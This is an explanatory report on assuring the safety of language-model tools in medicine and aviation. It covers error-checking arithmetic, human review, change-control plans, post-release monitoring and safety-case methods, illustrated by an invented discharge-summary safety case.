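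Now suppose the patient says, "It was one sixty last night, and now it's sixty." A reading of 60 is dangerously low, and the app should tell the patient to eat something sweet. If the Conversation Service records 160 instead, the patient doesn't get that instruction. The cap on dose changes doesn't help, because the danger comes from the missing instruction. If the patient also mentions feeling shaky, that could trigger the right response, but only if the same service records the symptom.

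A maker could add safeguards at this point, much like the input manager in an aircraft:

- A range check would reject a reading of 1,600 but accept 160.
- A confirmation screen would show "160 now" and ask the patient to approve it.
- A glucose meter connected by Bluetooth would send the reading without any speech.

UpDoc can receive readings from a connected meter, the most reliable of these options because it bypasses the language model. Asking patients to confirm values is less reliable because low blood sugar can cause confusion. If the service misrecorded one spoken value in 200, 10,000 patients who each reported one value a day would produce about 18,000 wrong values a year. Even if patients caught 95 percent of them on the confirmation screen, about 900 would still reach the algorithm. Most would probably do no harm, but a safety case would need evidence for that.

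### Independent checking of a maintenance assistant

Aviation has a related rule for software tools that maintenance organisations and other approved bodies use on the ground. In September 2026, EASA told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a tool may not need approval, which it calls qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies the output. If people rely on unverified output in safety-related work, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

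The rule could apply to an assistant that the Lufthansa Group has been investigating with EASA. EASA (2025) describes it only as a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. A mechanic using such an assistant might report low pressure in an aircraft's left hydraulic pump. The assistant might then suggest that the pressure sensor is faulty and quote a test from the maintenance manual. The mechanic would be relying on the assistant in several ways, some easier to verify than others.

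A conventional program can check the quotation against the current manual for that aircraft. The mechanic can check the diagnosis by running the test, whose result doesn't depend on what the assistant suggested. It is much harder to check that the assistant hasn't overlooked a more dangerous cause, such as a leak. The mechanic would have to work through the manual's whole list of possible causes, which is the work the assistant was used to avoid.

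The airline can resolve this by deciding what the assistant may change. If mechanics must complete the whole procedure and the assistant only suggests where to start, a bad suggestion wastes time but leaves no check undone. The airline would then have a good argument that the tool needs no qualification. If mechanics may stop at the first confirmed fault, they rely on the assistant to rule out other faults, and EASA's second condition applies.

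The mechanic also needs to check the assistant's answer independently, by searching the manual without the assistant's help. A mechanic who only follows the assistant's link to the manual can confirm that the passage exists, but may not notice that another passage fits the fault better.

### When the checker misses the same errors

Even a good checker may protect much less than its test results suggest. Suppose the letter tool makes errors in 2 percent of summaries and a checker misses 5 percent of errors. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, 0.1 percent of summaries contain an error after checking.

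Now suppose the checker can't detect half of the tool's errors at all, perhaps because it misreads the same abbreviations, and misses 5 percent of the rest. Half of the 2 percent gets through untouched, so the remaining error rate is about 1 percent, ten times as high. In general, if the model's error rate is *e*, the checker is blind to a share *b* of the errors and it misses a share *m* of the others, the remaining rate is

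e × [b + (1 − b) × m]

| Share of errors the checker can't detect | Remaining error rate | Errors in 50,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 50 |
| 10% | 0.29% | 145 |
| 50% | 1.05% | 525 |
| All | 2.00% | 1,000 |

If a checker is blind to half the errors, improving it in other ways hardly helps. Reducing *m* from 5 percent to 1 percent lowers the number of errors it leaves from 525 to 505. The same reduction lowers the number from 50 to 10 for a checker with no blind spots.

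Nuclear engineers also worry that identical copies of control software will fail at the same time. *GURU* cites work by Liu and Ma that says these failures come mainly from faults the copies share, and that the established defence is design diversity. A checker for a language model should therefore work as differently from the model as possible, which rules out a second copy. A model from another company is probably better, but the two may have learned from much of the same text, so the maker can't assume that their errors are independent.

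The maker can measure the overlap with real errors. Testers tend to plant errors that are easy to imagine, and a checker may catch 95 percent of those while missing more than half of the errors the model makes. Collecting real errors is expensive. At an error rate of 2 percent, doctors would have to check 5,000 summaries to find about 100 errors, which would take almost 1,700 hours if two doctors each spent ten minutes on every summary.

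A conventional checker can also have blind spots, but an engineer can find them by reading the code, and nobody can list a language model's blind spots in this way. Suppose a letter reads "Reduce furosemide from 80 mg to 40 mg" and the summary lists furosemide 80 mg. A program that looks for the same drug and dose in the letter will find both and pass the summary. An engineer who sees this flaw in the code can add a rule that sends any letter with two doses for one drug to a doctor.

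A conventional program can check only what its rules describe. CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* reports on VeriFact, a Stanford system that compares statements in a model-written clinical document with facts in the patient's electronic record. Because VeriFact uses AI, it can handle statements that have no fixed form, such as "the pain improved after surgery". But it may also miss the same errors that the writing model makes, so a maker would have to test it on that model's real errors before multiplying the two error rates.

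### Human review as a safeguard

Many makers plan to have a person check the output, and the same formula applies to that check. A doctor and a language model are unlikely to misread an abbreviation for the same reason, so human review is more independent than review by a second model. But a doctor who reads only the summary can't see what it leaves out. If half the errors are omissions, the doctor can't catch that half, and the remaining error rate is again about 1 percent. Omissions also made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The maker therefore has to say whether the doctor will read the original letter and whether there will be time for it.

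There is no general figure for how often reviewers miss a model's errors, so a maker can't copy one into a safety case. EASA warns that people may trust AI systems too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, but its paper gives no miss rate. The FDA concluded from human-factors studies of UpDoc that patients could use the app without dangerous mistakes. The decision summary doesn't report how many patients would notice a glucose value the app had recorded wrongly.

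Asgari et al. and Wu et al. both found that even reviewers whose main task is checking don't always agree. A doctor with a full waiting room has other things to do and could easily overlook errors that those reviewers would find.

Reviewers may also become less careful as the model improves. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new version reduces the error rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Doctors now see 199 correct summaries for every wrong one, instead of 49, and start to skim. If they then miss 30 percent of errors instead of 5 percent, the share of summaries with an uncaught error rises from 0.1 percent to 0.15 percent, even though the model makes a quarter as many errors. The maker should therefore measure the model and its reviewers together, and repeat the measurement after an update.

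A hospital can do this by planting errors in ordinary work and, before they affect a patient, removing any that the doctor misses. To claim a miss rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, the hospital would need the doctor to catch 59 planted errors in a row. It should plant omissions as well as wrong doses, and model both on errors the tool has actually made.

Reviewers also need a chance to act. The ASTM standard allows a person to serve as the recovery function, and one of its examples is a machine-learning autopilot with the human pilot as a second backup. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls, and a sudden turn is a clear sign that something is wrong. A reviewer gets no such sign from a fluent summary that omits an allergy. In the F-16 incident, the instructor noticed the danger but could only shout over the radio.

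There are also legal reasons to keep a person involved. The law firm McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool, partly because US states regulate who may practise medicine. It advises healthcare providers to define where a doctor must intervene and to document how the oversight works. These steps establish who is responsible for checking the AI's output, but providers still have to find out how many errors the doctors catch.

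### Free text that no simple rule can judge

Containment works for the drone because a short formula determines whether it can still stop, and for UpDoc's dose changes because a program can calculate the 20 percent limit. The chest-pain chatbot has no comparable quantity to measure. Whether "You can rest at home" is safe depends on everything the user has said and on anything the chatbot should have asked but didn't.

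The chatbot's maker could restrict it to fixed wording for each of its three kinds of advice. This would prevent it from inventing a treatment, but a program still couldn't check whether it had chosen the right reply. The maker could add a rule that sends an ambulance whenever someone mentions arm or jaw pain. The rule would catch some errors, but it would miss a heart attack that feels like indigestion and send an ambulance to someone with toothache.

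Longer replies are even harder to limit. Suppose a chatbot must never tell patients to stop taking the blood thinner warfarin. A program that blocks the words "stop taking" would block the good advice "Don't stop taking your warfarin" but allow "Most people in your position find they no longer need it", which could lead to a stroke. The maker could keep adding forbidden phrases without ever covering every way of expressing the idea.

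Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Run-time assurance requires conditions that a system can monitor and enforce, and they note that many open-ended tasks are difficult even to specify. A safe fallback is often available, since a chatbot can always hand the conversation to a nurse, but the system lacks a trusted monitor to detect when it should. If the maker uses another language model as the monitor, the safety claim depends on that model's error rate and on how many errors the two models share.

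The maker can still put fixed limits on parts of such a product. A program can check any dose in a reply against a drug database, and the maker can show every user a fixed message about when to call an ambulance. For the rest of the reply, the maker can either replace free text with approved wording, as UpDoc's maker did in effect by leaving the dose to an algorithm, or rely on testing and human review.

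## Keeping approval valid when the model changes

Where no program can check a model's output, the safety case rests on test results, which apply only to the version tested. For a language-model product, that version, which engineers call a configuration, includes the model's weights, the prompt, the documents it retrieves, its settings, the safeguards and the software that runs them. A change to any part can invalidate the results. Asgari and colleagues saw major errors increase after the developers made a change they expected to help. An authority therefore approves one configuration, and both aviation and medicine need rules for what happens when the maker changes it.

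### Configuration control in aviation

Under configuration control, an aircraft maker records every part and software version in an approved design, and nobody may change one without a documented decision. Changes with no appreciable effect on airworthiness go through a light procedure, while the aviation authority looks more closely at major ones.

Traceability reduces the amount of retesting a change requires. If engineers lower the landing-gear horn's threshold from 500 feet to 400, they can follow the links from that requirement to the affected code and tests, and rerun only those tests. A team that retrains the letter-summarising model has no such links, so it has to repeat every test.

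The duty to keep an aircraft safe after approval is called continued airworthiness. Makers must report dangerous failures, and the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to fix them. In October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost height on its way from Cancún to Newark, and several people were hurt. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. In late November, EASA ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft, about 6,000 according to Airbus, before flying them again. For most, the fix was to reinstall the previous software.

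That fix was quick because the airlines knew which version each aircraft had and could still get the old one. The maker of a device that uses a hosted language model may not know which version it is running or be able to return to an earlier one.

### What a PCCP must contain

In the United States, the maker of a device cleared through the 510(k) procedure must file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but can record smaller changes in its own files. This suits a pump that changes every few years, but National Law Review points out that AI software may need repeated adjustment, and that each adjustment could require a new submission.

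A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) like UpDoc's lets the maker seek approval once for its planned changes, by listing them when it submits the device. According to Covington, the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so. The agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers the three main routes to market: 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices.

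A plan has three parts. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) describes them in an account of the FDA's parallel draft for devices of every kind:

- The description of modifications lists each change individually, with the reason for it.
- The modification protocol gives the methods and the pass marks, fixed in advance, for developing, testing and releasing each change. The FDA recommends a table showing which parts of the protocol apply to which change.
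- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA Group adds that the protocol should cover how the maker will tell users about an update, train them and monitor the device afterwards. If the letter tool counted as a device, part of its plan might look like this:

| Planned change | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accept letters from a second record system | 3,000 letters from that system | No wrong doses |
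| Retrain on newer letters from the same hospitals | 3,000 letters the model has not seen | No wrong doses, and no more omissions than before |
| Move the medicines to the top of the screen | 60 planted errors, shown to doctors | Doctors catch at least 57 |

RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* reports that the FDA's draft principles also cover whether the proposed changes are specific enough. Changes are easy to specify for a program that looks for fractures in X-rays. It still answers yes or no after retraining, so the maker can compare the old and new versions by counting missed fractures and false alarms on the same set of images. UpDoc's plan is specific in another way, because it keeps the dosing logic fixed through every change.

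A new language model is much harder to describe in advance. It may refuse different requests, format its answers differently or offer unrequested advice that the old one didn't. Hall Render reports that the FDA thinks changes to generative devices may be difficult to specify fully.

A plan that lets a maker "replace the model with any later version that passes these tests" depends entirely on the tests. This seems reasonable for a model that only turns spoken glucose readings into numbers, because the tests can cover nearly everything the model is allowed to do. It would be reckless for the chest-pain chatbot, because the tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of while looking at the old model.

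### When another company owns the model

PCCPs are designed for makers who decide when their products change. Many generative devices run on a model that belongs to another company, which updates it for customers in every industry and eventually withdraws it. The FDA raises this case in its August 2026 discussion paper, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the options. The agency might let makers record some changes in their own quality systems and require them to get its authorisation before making others. It hasn't said which changes would need authorisation.

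The maker is under the most pressure when its supplier withdraws the model. Suppose the supplier of the letter tool's model gives 90 days' notice. Testing a replacement on 3,000 letters takes 1,000 hours of doctors' time, or ten weeks for ten doctors who each give ten hours a week. That leaves 20 days for FDA review, but the FDA's target for a 510(k) is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. Unless a PCCP already covers the replacement, the maker will have to take the product off the market temporarily or sell an unapproved version.

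The simplest precaution is to fix the version, either by keeping a copy of the model or by specifying an exact version of a hosted one. With a hosted model, however, the supplier may change the filters around it or the software that runs it, and the fixed version is available only until the supplier retires it. A frozen model also becomes outdated, because its training data doesn't cover drugs that came onto the market later and the letters it receives will change. Lenz notes that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change after release triggers new verification, but a generative device's performance may drift without any design change.

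A contract can require notice of updates. Hall Render advises companies to look at audit rights, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans as well. These terms are worth having, but a small device maker has little power to negotiate with a supplier for whom medicine may be a minor market. Even when the maker is notified of an update, it still has to find out how the change affects discharge letters.

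When the model changes, the maker can repeat its benchmarks. The FDA suggests that results from before approval could serve as a baseline for testing the same capabilities in a modified device. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a test every night to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model. Reruns are good at detecting such changes, but they don't test new kinds of letter, because the questions stay the same.

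An unchanged or improved score can also hide new errors. Suppose the old model got 20 of 1,000 test letters wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong, but 12 of those 15 are letters the old model got right. Doctors who had learned to distrust the tool on one abbreviation now face mistakes they have never seen. The maker should compare the totals and also read the letters on which the two versions differ.

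### A confidential file on the foundation model

The device maker could better decide what to test if it knew how the supplier had built the model. Suppliers rarely tell customers this, so the FDA has suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies adapt. The supplier would send confidential information straight to the FDA, and a device maker could refer to the file in its own submission with the supplier's permission. The agency already runs a master file programme for devices, so only this use of it would be new.

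Hall Render says a file might contain the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known limitations and failure modes, results on health benchmarks and for different groups of patients, and commitments about updates. One file could serve many devices, so the FDA would not have to read the same material repeatedly. But the file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe.

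Under this arrangement, the FDA's reviewers could read about a failure mode that the device maker is not allowed to see, even though the device maker writes the hazard analysis. If the file records that the model confuses micrograms with milligrams in long documents, the maker of the letter tool needs to know that more than anyone. A file also describes only one version of the model, so it goes out of date when the supplier releases an update.

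Suppliers may choose not to take part. In a question that Innolitics quotes, the FDA concedes that they have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a master file could help a supplier win medical customers, which is plausible for a company that wants the business. In aviation, an engine maker normally holds its own type certificate and has its own duty to report failures, so an aircraft maker can rely on the authority's oversight of the engine. A master file would not give the model's supplier a comparable duty.

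### How long a doubled error rate goes unnoticed

Whoever owns the model, somebody has to check the product in use. Suppose the letter tool gets 1 percent of summaries wrong, and an update doubles this to 2 percent. Doctors review a random sample of the summaries. The hospital will tolerate a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, which statisticians call the power of the test. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of summaries to review is roughly

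n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants are the normal distribution's values for the 5 percent and the 80 percent. The formula gives 792 summaries, or about 800, which takes four weeks at 200 a week. The doctors would expect 8 errors in 800 at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and the hospital could set the alarm at 13. Because errors come in whole numbers, the chance of a false alarm is then closer to 6 percent than 5.

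A hospital that produces 50,000 summaries a year issues about 3,800 in those four weeks. If each belongs to a different patient, about 77 patients get a wrong summary instead of 38. Suppose all these errors are wrong doses, doctors miss one in 20, and one in ten of the missed errors harms the patient. The extra errors then have roughly a one in five chance of harming somebody. If 100 such hospitals use the same model and each takes four weeks to notice, the extra errors harm about 19 people.

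Smaller changes and rarer errors take much longer to detect:

| Change in error rate | Summaries to review | Time at 200 a week | Summaries issued meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | About 240 | 8 days | 1,100 |
| 1% to 2% | About 800 | 4 weeks | 3,800 |
| 1% to 1.5% | About 2,800 | 14 weeks | 13,600 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 8,000 | 40 weeks | 38,600 |

These times are optimistic. The first four-week check misses one doubling in five, and an update that arrives halfway through takes longer to detect because the sample includes summaries from before the update. The hospital would also run 13 checks a year, and with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, it would have about an even chance of at least one. Methods that update a running total after every summary can detect a change sooner, but they also involve a tradeoff between speed and false alarms.

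Hospitals can detect a bad update much faster by pooling their results. If 100 hospitals each review eight summaries a week and send the results to the maker, the maker has 800 results after one week. However, pooling does not help detect a problem at a single hospital. If one hospital adopts a new letter template and its error rate doubles, the rate across all 100 rises only from 1 percent to 1.01 percent.

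If two doctors each spend ten minutes on every summary, reviewing 200 summaries a week takes 67 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and acknowledges that somebody would have to evaluate them too. These agents can also change. The earlier judge caught 90 percent of errors and passed 98 percent of correct summaries. If its supplier updates it and it now passes only 97 percent of correct ones, it will flag 3.9 percent of all summaries instead of 2.9 percent. The hospital would see an apparent rise in errors even though the letter tool had not changed.

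### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The most important question in the FDA's paper is whether the agency should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if the maker monitors it more closely after release. Makers might periodically retest the device against its original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of its output, and watch for drift.

Innolitics has campaigned for this trade since 2024. It argues that a study done months before launch covers only one version and one group of patients, and that real use exposes failures no study could have predicted. It adds that a young company has to pay for the study before it has earned anything. Innolitics sells regulatory services to these companies, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the argument about real use doesn't depend on who makes it. 24x7 Magazine reported that the American Hospital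 Association, whose members buy the devices, likewise told the FDA in December 2025 that AI can introduce risks that may emerge only after deployment.

The arithmetic also gives the proposal some support. The hospital in the example reviews 200 of about 960 summaries a week, so each wrong summary has about a one in five chance of being reviewed. On average, about five wrong summaries go out before reviewers find one, whatever the error rate. If the maker instead sells to 100 hospitals at once and still reviews only 200 summaries a week in total, that average rises to about 480. The danger depends heavily on the share of summaries checked, which is a good reason to release a device in one or two hospitals before the rest.

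Patients carry the risk of a less thoroughly tested device during this period, though, and many won't know that the evidence for it is incomplete. The maker benefits by earning revenue earlier. A hospital that has reorganised its clinics around a tool may also be slow to stop using it, even after monitoring shows a problem.

Harm can also go unreported. A doctor who notices a wrong dose in a summary and corrects it may not think it worth reporting. If the doctor misses the error, the patient may be harmed, but nobody connects the harm with the summary. Voluntary reports are therefore least likely to include the most important cases, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence of safety. Monitoring can replace pre-release evidence only if reviewers check a random sample of summaries against the original letters.

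It is also unclear who would do this monitoring. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices, it received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive reports that the commenters disagreed. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release. Medical groups said that reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules instead of adding requirements. If manufacturers got the lighter review and nobody took on the heavier monitoring, patients would be worse off than they are now.

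Lenz doubts that the FDA will do this. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to leave those questions until after release. Lenz adds that the FDA may need new legal powers for some of its monitoring ideas.

The case for early release is weak when the maker can get realistic evidence without exposing anyone to risk. The letter tool's maker can do this through shadow deployment, so it has little excuse for releasing the tool early. The case is stronger for the chest-pain chatbot because its maker needs real conversations, but an early mistake could be fatal. A small supervised release, with a nurse reading each reply before the user does, would provide much of the same evidence at far less risk.

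### TEMPO and the British approach

The FDA is already trying a version of the trade. In December 2025 it announced Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), a pilot for digital health devices in general. TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a scheme in which Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays for better results in chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, back pain and depression. The FDA planned to choose up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. These manufacturers could ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while they supply their devices to patients in the scheme and collect data on how the devices perform.

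Such a decision is called enforcement discretion. Unlike approval, it involves no FDA finding that the device is safe and effective. The FDA expects the maker to use the data to apply for authorisation later. TEMPO could show whether makers deliver the monitoring they promise, which nobody can learn from comments on a discussion paper. However, its results may look better than they would across all makers, because volunteers selected by the FDA are probably more careful than average. With at most 40 manufacturers, it could also easily miss rare harms.

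Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has strengthened monitoring without offering a lighter review in return. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had to follow more detailed rules on collecting safety data and report most serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30. The MHRA supports change plans in principle, and in 2023 it published five guiding principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada: a plan should be focused, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life.

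The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators test ways to gather evidence on difficult products. Early projects included a language model that answers questions from clinical guidelines and a service that monitors hospitals' AI tools for drift. Unlike TEMPO, the Airlock doesn't exempt products from the normal rules. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission on a new framework for AI in healthcare and asked for recommendations in 2026.

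## Building the argument and judging confidence in it

The maker of a medical AI product may have a hazard log, test results, a code review and a plan for updates, and still not have shown that the product is safe. Somebody has to explain why this evidence supports that conclusion and how sure they are of it. Safety engineers write this explanation in a standard notation so that a reviewer can check it for gaps.

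### Two notations

Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) uses the three parts that the FDA recommends for infusion pumps. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed at York in the 1990s, draws the same reasoning as a diagram:

| Part of the case | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker wants to show | Claim | Goal, in a rectangle |
| Why the support below it is enough | Argument | Strategy, in a parallelogram |
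| The facts at the bottom | Evidence | Solution, in a circle |
| The conditions under which the claim applies | Usually part of the claim | Context, in a rounded box |

GSN also marks unfinished work, using a diamond under any goal that nobody has supported yet. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds black squares at the steps that most need defending. Each square points to a separate argument about confidence, which might explain why a reader should believe that the list of hazards is complete.

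The choice of notation matters little. Both notations make missing support easy to see, but drawing an arrow between two boxes doesn't make the reasoning valid, and the pump argument that overlooked a cracked tube would look complete in either.

### A safety case for discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary for the patient's general practitioner (GP), covering the diagnosis, treatment, medicines and follow-up. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft these summaries from patients' records. The hospital runs its own copy of the model, and a ward doctor corrects and signs each draft.

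The safety case below and all its figures are invented. The words in brackets show what each claim mainly rests on. A "doubt" is a reason a claim might be false, which safety engineers call a defeater.

- Top claim: doctors on the hospital's adult medical wards can safely use version 4 of the tool to draft discharge summaries.
  - Context: "safely" means that fewer than 2 percent of signed summaries contain a serious error, one that could change the patient's treatment. An audit found such errors in 3 percent of the summaries that doctors wrote themselves.
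  - Context: a doctor who has treated the patient reads, corrects and signs every draft.
  - Doubt: a low average could hide a rare error that kills.
  - Claim 1 (judgment): the hazard log covers every important way in which a draft could harm a patient.
    - Evidence: doctors, pharmacists and GPs held three workshops and compared their list with two years of incident reports.
    - Doubt: the model may make a mistake that doctors don't, such as recording a relative's illness as the patient's own.
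  - Claim 2 (fixed component): the medicines and allergies in the draft are the ones in the prescribing record.
    - Argument: a conventional program copies both lists into locked fields that the model can't change.
    - Evidence: engineers traced the program's code to its requirements, and it passed all its tests.
    - Doubt: the prescribing record may be wrong.
    - Doubt: the model may contradict the list elsewhere in the draft.
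  - Claim 3 (measured rate): under trial conditions, fewer than 2 percent of signed summaries contain a serious error.
    - Evidence: two doctors compared 1,000 signed summaries with the full records and found serious errors in 10. The upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is 1.7 percent.
    - Doubt: the reviewers may have missed errors, especially omissions.
  - Claim 4 (judgment): the error rate will stay as low in everyday use.
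    - Argument: the trial used a random sample of discharges from every ward that will have the tool.
    - Evidence: ward managers say that doctors will have as much time to check drafts as they had in the trial.
    - Doubt: doctors may start to skim once they trust the tool.
  - Claim 5 (fixed component): the hospital runs only the version it tested.
    - Evidence: at start-up, a program compares a digital fingerprint of the model, prompt and settings with the approved one, and shuts the tool down if they differ.
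    - Doubt: a new record system could change the notes that the model receives without changing the fingerprint.
  - Claim 6 (judgment): the hospital will stop using the tool if the error rate doubles.
    - Evidence: doctors will review 200 random summaries a week, which gives them an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent in about four weeks.
    - Doubt: managers may cut the reviewers' hours, or keep the tool after an alarm because the wards have come to depend on it.

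Only claim 3 rests on a measured rate, and its usefulness depends on claims 4 and 5. If claim 4 is false, the trial result doesn't apply to ordinary wards, and if claim 5 is false, the result may not apply to the tool at all.

The doubts under claim 2 show why a fixed component doesn't settle a matter completely. Habli and colleagues describe a study of how nurses give drugs by drip in intensive care. Under the written procedure, the prescription comes first. In an emergency, a nurse may give the drug on a doctor's spoken order, and the doctor enters the prescription later. If the doctor forgets, the program will copy a list with a drug missing and still pass all its tests. The hospital could have a pharmacist confirm the record before discharge, but the claim would then depend partly on the pharmacist.

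The hospital can answer the other doubt with a second program that rejects any draft whose free text names a drug. That raises a new doubt, because the model might refer to a drug without naming it, as in "she should stop the blood thinner." The team could have the program reject more phrases, measure how often such sentences appear, or accept the remaining risk and write down why.

The doubt about the top claim is harder to answer. The hospital could set a separate limit for errors that might kill. But even if the reviewers found no such errors in the 1,000 summaries, the trial would support a limit no lower than 0.3 percent, which would allow up to 60 such errors a year across 20,000 discharges.

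### Extending established practice to AI

York's AMLAS method, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, covers the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. It has six stages, in which the maker defines the model's role in the wider system, sets its safety requirements, manages the data, trains the model, verifies it and deploys it. Each stage produces an argument, and together these arguments support the claim that the model meets the wider system's requirements for it.

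Habli and colleagues, who include some of AMLAS's developers, give the example of a satellite that looks for wildfires. Its designers identified two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm. They required the system to find 95 percent of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest and to locate each within 200 metres. They also capped false alarms at the current service's average of 52 a month. These requirements are easy to test because a fire is either there or not. The discharge tool's designers would need doctors to agree on which omissions matter before they could test for them.

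A second example shows how AMLAS can change a model's training. York researchers examined a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous. Clinicians had made large changes in 3 percent of the cases, but the model recommended them in 35 percent. The researchers changed the model's training objective to penalize large dose changes, made some other adjustments, and retrained it. The retrained model recommended large changes in 8 percent of the same cases.

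That is a big improvement, although the model still recommended large changes almost three times as often as clinicians made them. The method worked because a change of dose is a number that the researchers could put into a formula. Nobody has a comparable formula for "leaves out something the GP needs to know". A hospital that licenses a general-purpose model also can't complete the data stage for the original training, and it would face the same obstacle under EASA's learning assurance.

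BIG, which stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", places the argument about the model inside two larger ones. The first is about the whole system, including monitoring, backups and the people who use the model. Above it is an ethical argument, which covers who benefits from the system and who carries its risks. One of its claims is that no group gets only risk from the system.

This raises two concerns about the discharge tool. First, doctors save time while patients carry the risk, which may be greater for patients whose notes were taken through an interpreter. Second, Habli and colleagues warn that staff may not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system. If junior doctors hesitate to correct a draft, claim 4 may not hold, even if the training manual requires human review.

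### New claim types and recorded doubts

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, think that extending established practice is not enough. They say it relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, whereas developers discover what a generative model can do only after training it. They concede that traditional safety cases already deal with probability, human operators and gradual change, but argue that with generative models more of the uncertainty remains after the design is finished, when a supplier may also change the model without asking.

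A review of 112 publications sorted claims, arguments and evidence into types and assembled them into four reusable patterns. One builds a case around continued testing for unexpected abilities, and another around updates. A third handles several safety thresholds that may conflict. The fourth is for tasks with no agreed right answer, where the maker claims only that the system is no worse than what it replaces. The discharge case uses a similar comparison, since the hospital chose its 2 percent limit by looking at the doctors' own 3 percent.

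Lee and colleagues tried the fourth pattern on a government pilot in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for a person paired with the model. The researchers had set a limit of 5 percent and concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

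The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. On 200 bids, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than one bid. If each bid counted as either consistent or inconsistent, 6 inconsistent bids in 200 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6 percent, which is over the limit. Lee and colleagues report that they met the limit with 95 percent confidence, so they presumably measured inconsistency on a finer scale. Even so, two reviewers who agree can both be wrong. If a hospital measured only how often its doctors accepted the tool's drafts, doctors who accepted every draft without reading it would produce the best score.

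Assurance 2.0, by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the author of a case to look for doubts, record them in the case, and answer each one by providing evidence, changing the design or explicitly accepting it. An answer can raise a new doubt, as the second program for drug names did. The work is finished when nobody can think of a credible doubt that would change the decision.

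This standard is demanding, and it has the same weakness as a hazard list, because people may not think of every hazard. But it leaves a record that lets a reviewer see at once that the hospital considered an outdated prescribing record but not, for example, a patient with two record numbers. In a 2024 paper on AI, Bloomfield and Rushby also advised makers to trust the model as little as possible and guard it with simpler components, much like the locked fields.

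| Proposal | What it adds | Trial on a generative system |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A link from each hazard to the data, training and tests | None among Habli and colleagues' examples |
| BIG | Who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether people can overrule the system | Test results for one language model, but no full safety case |
| Lee and colleagues' patterns | Ready-made arguments for comparisons, updates and thresholds | A government pilot, tested on 200 synthetic bids |
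| Assurance 2.0 | A written record of doubts and answers | Apparently none |

Nobody appears to have published a full safety case using any of these methods for a generative system in routine medical or aviation use. The nearest medical example may be a 2025 safety case for deploying an AI tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer, but such a tool doesn't write free text. Habli and colleagues say case studies of real systems are urgently needed.

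### Criticism of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Leveson thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

The discharge case has an example of this fault. To support claim 4, its author asked ward managers whether doctors would have time to check the drafts, and the managers said yes. Someone trying to disprove the claim would have gone to a ward on a Friday evening and timed the doctors.

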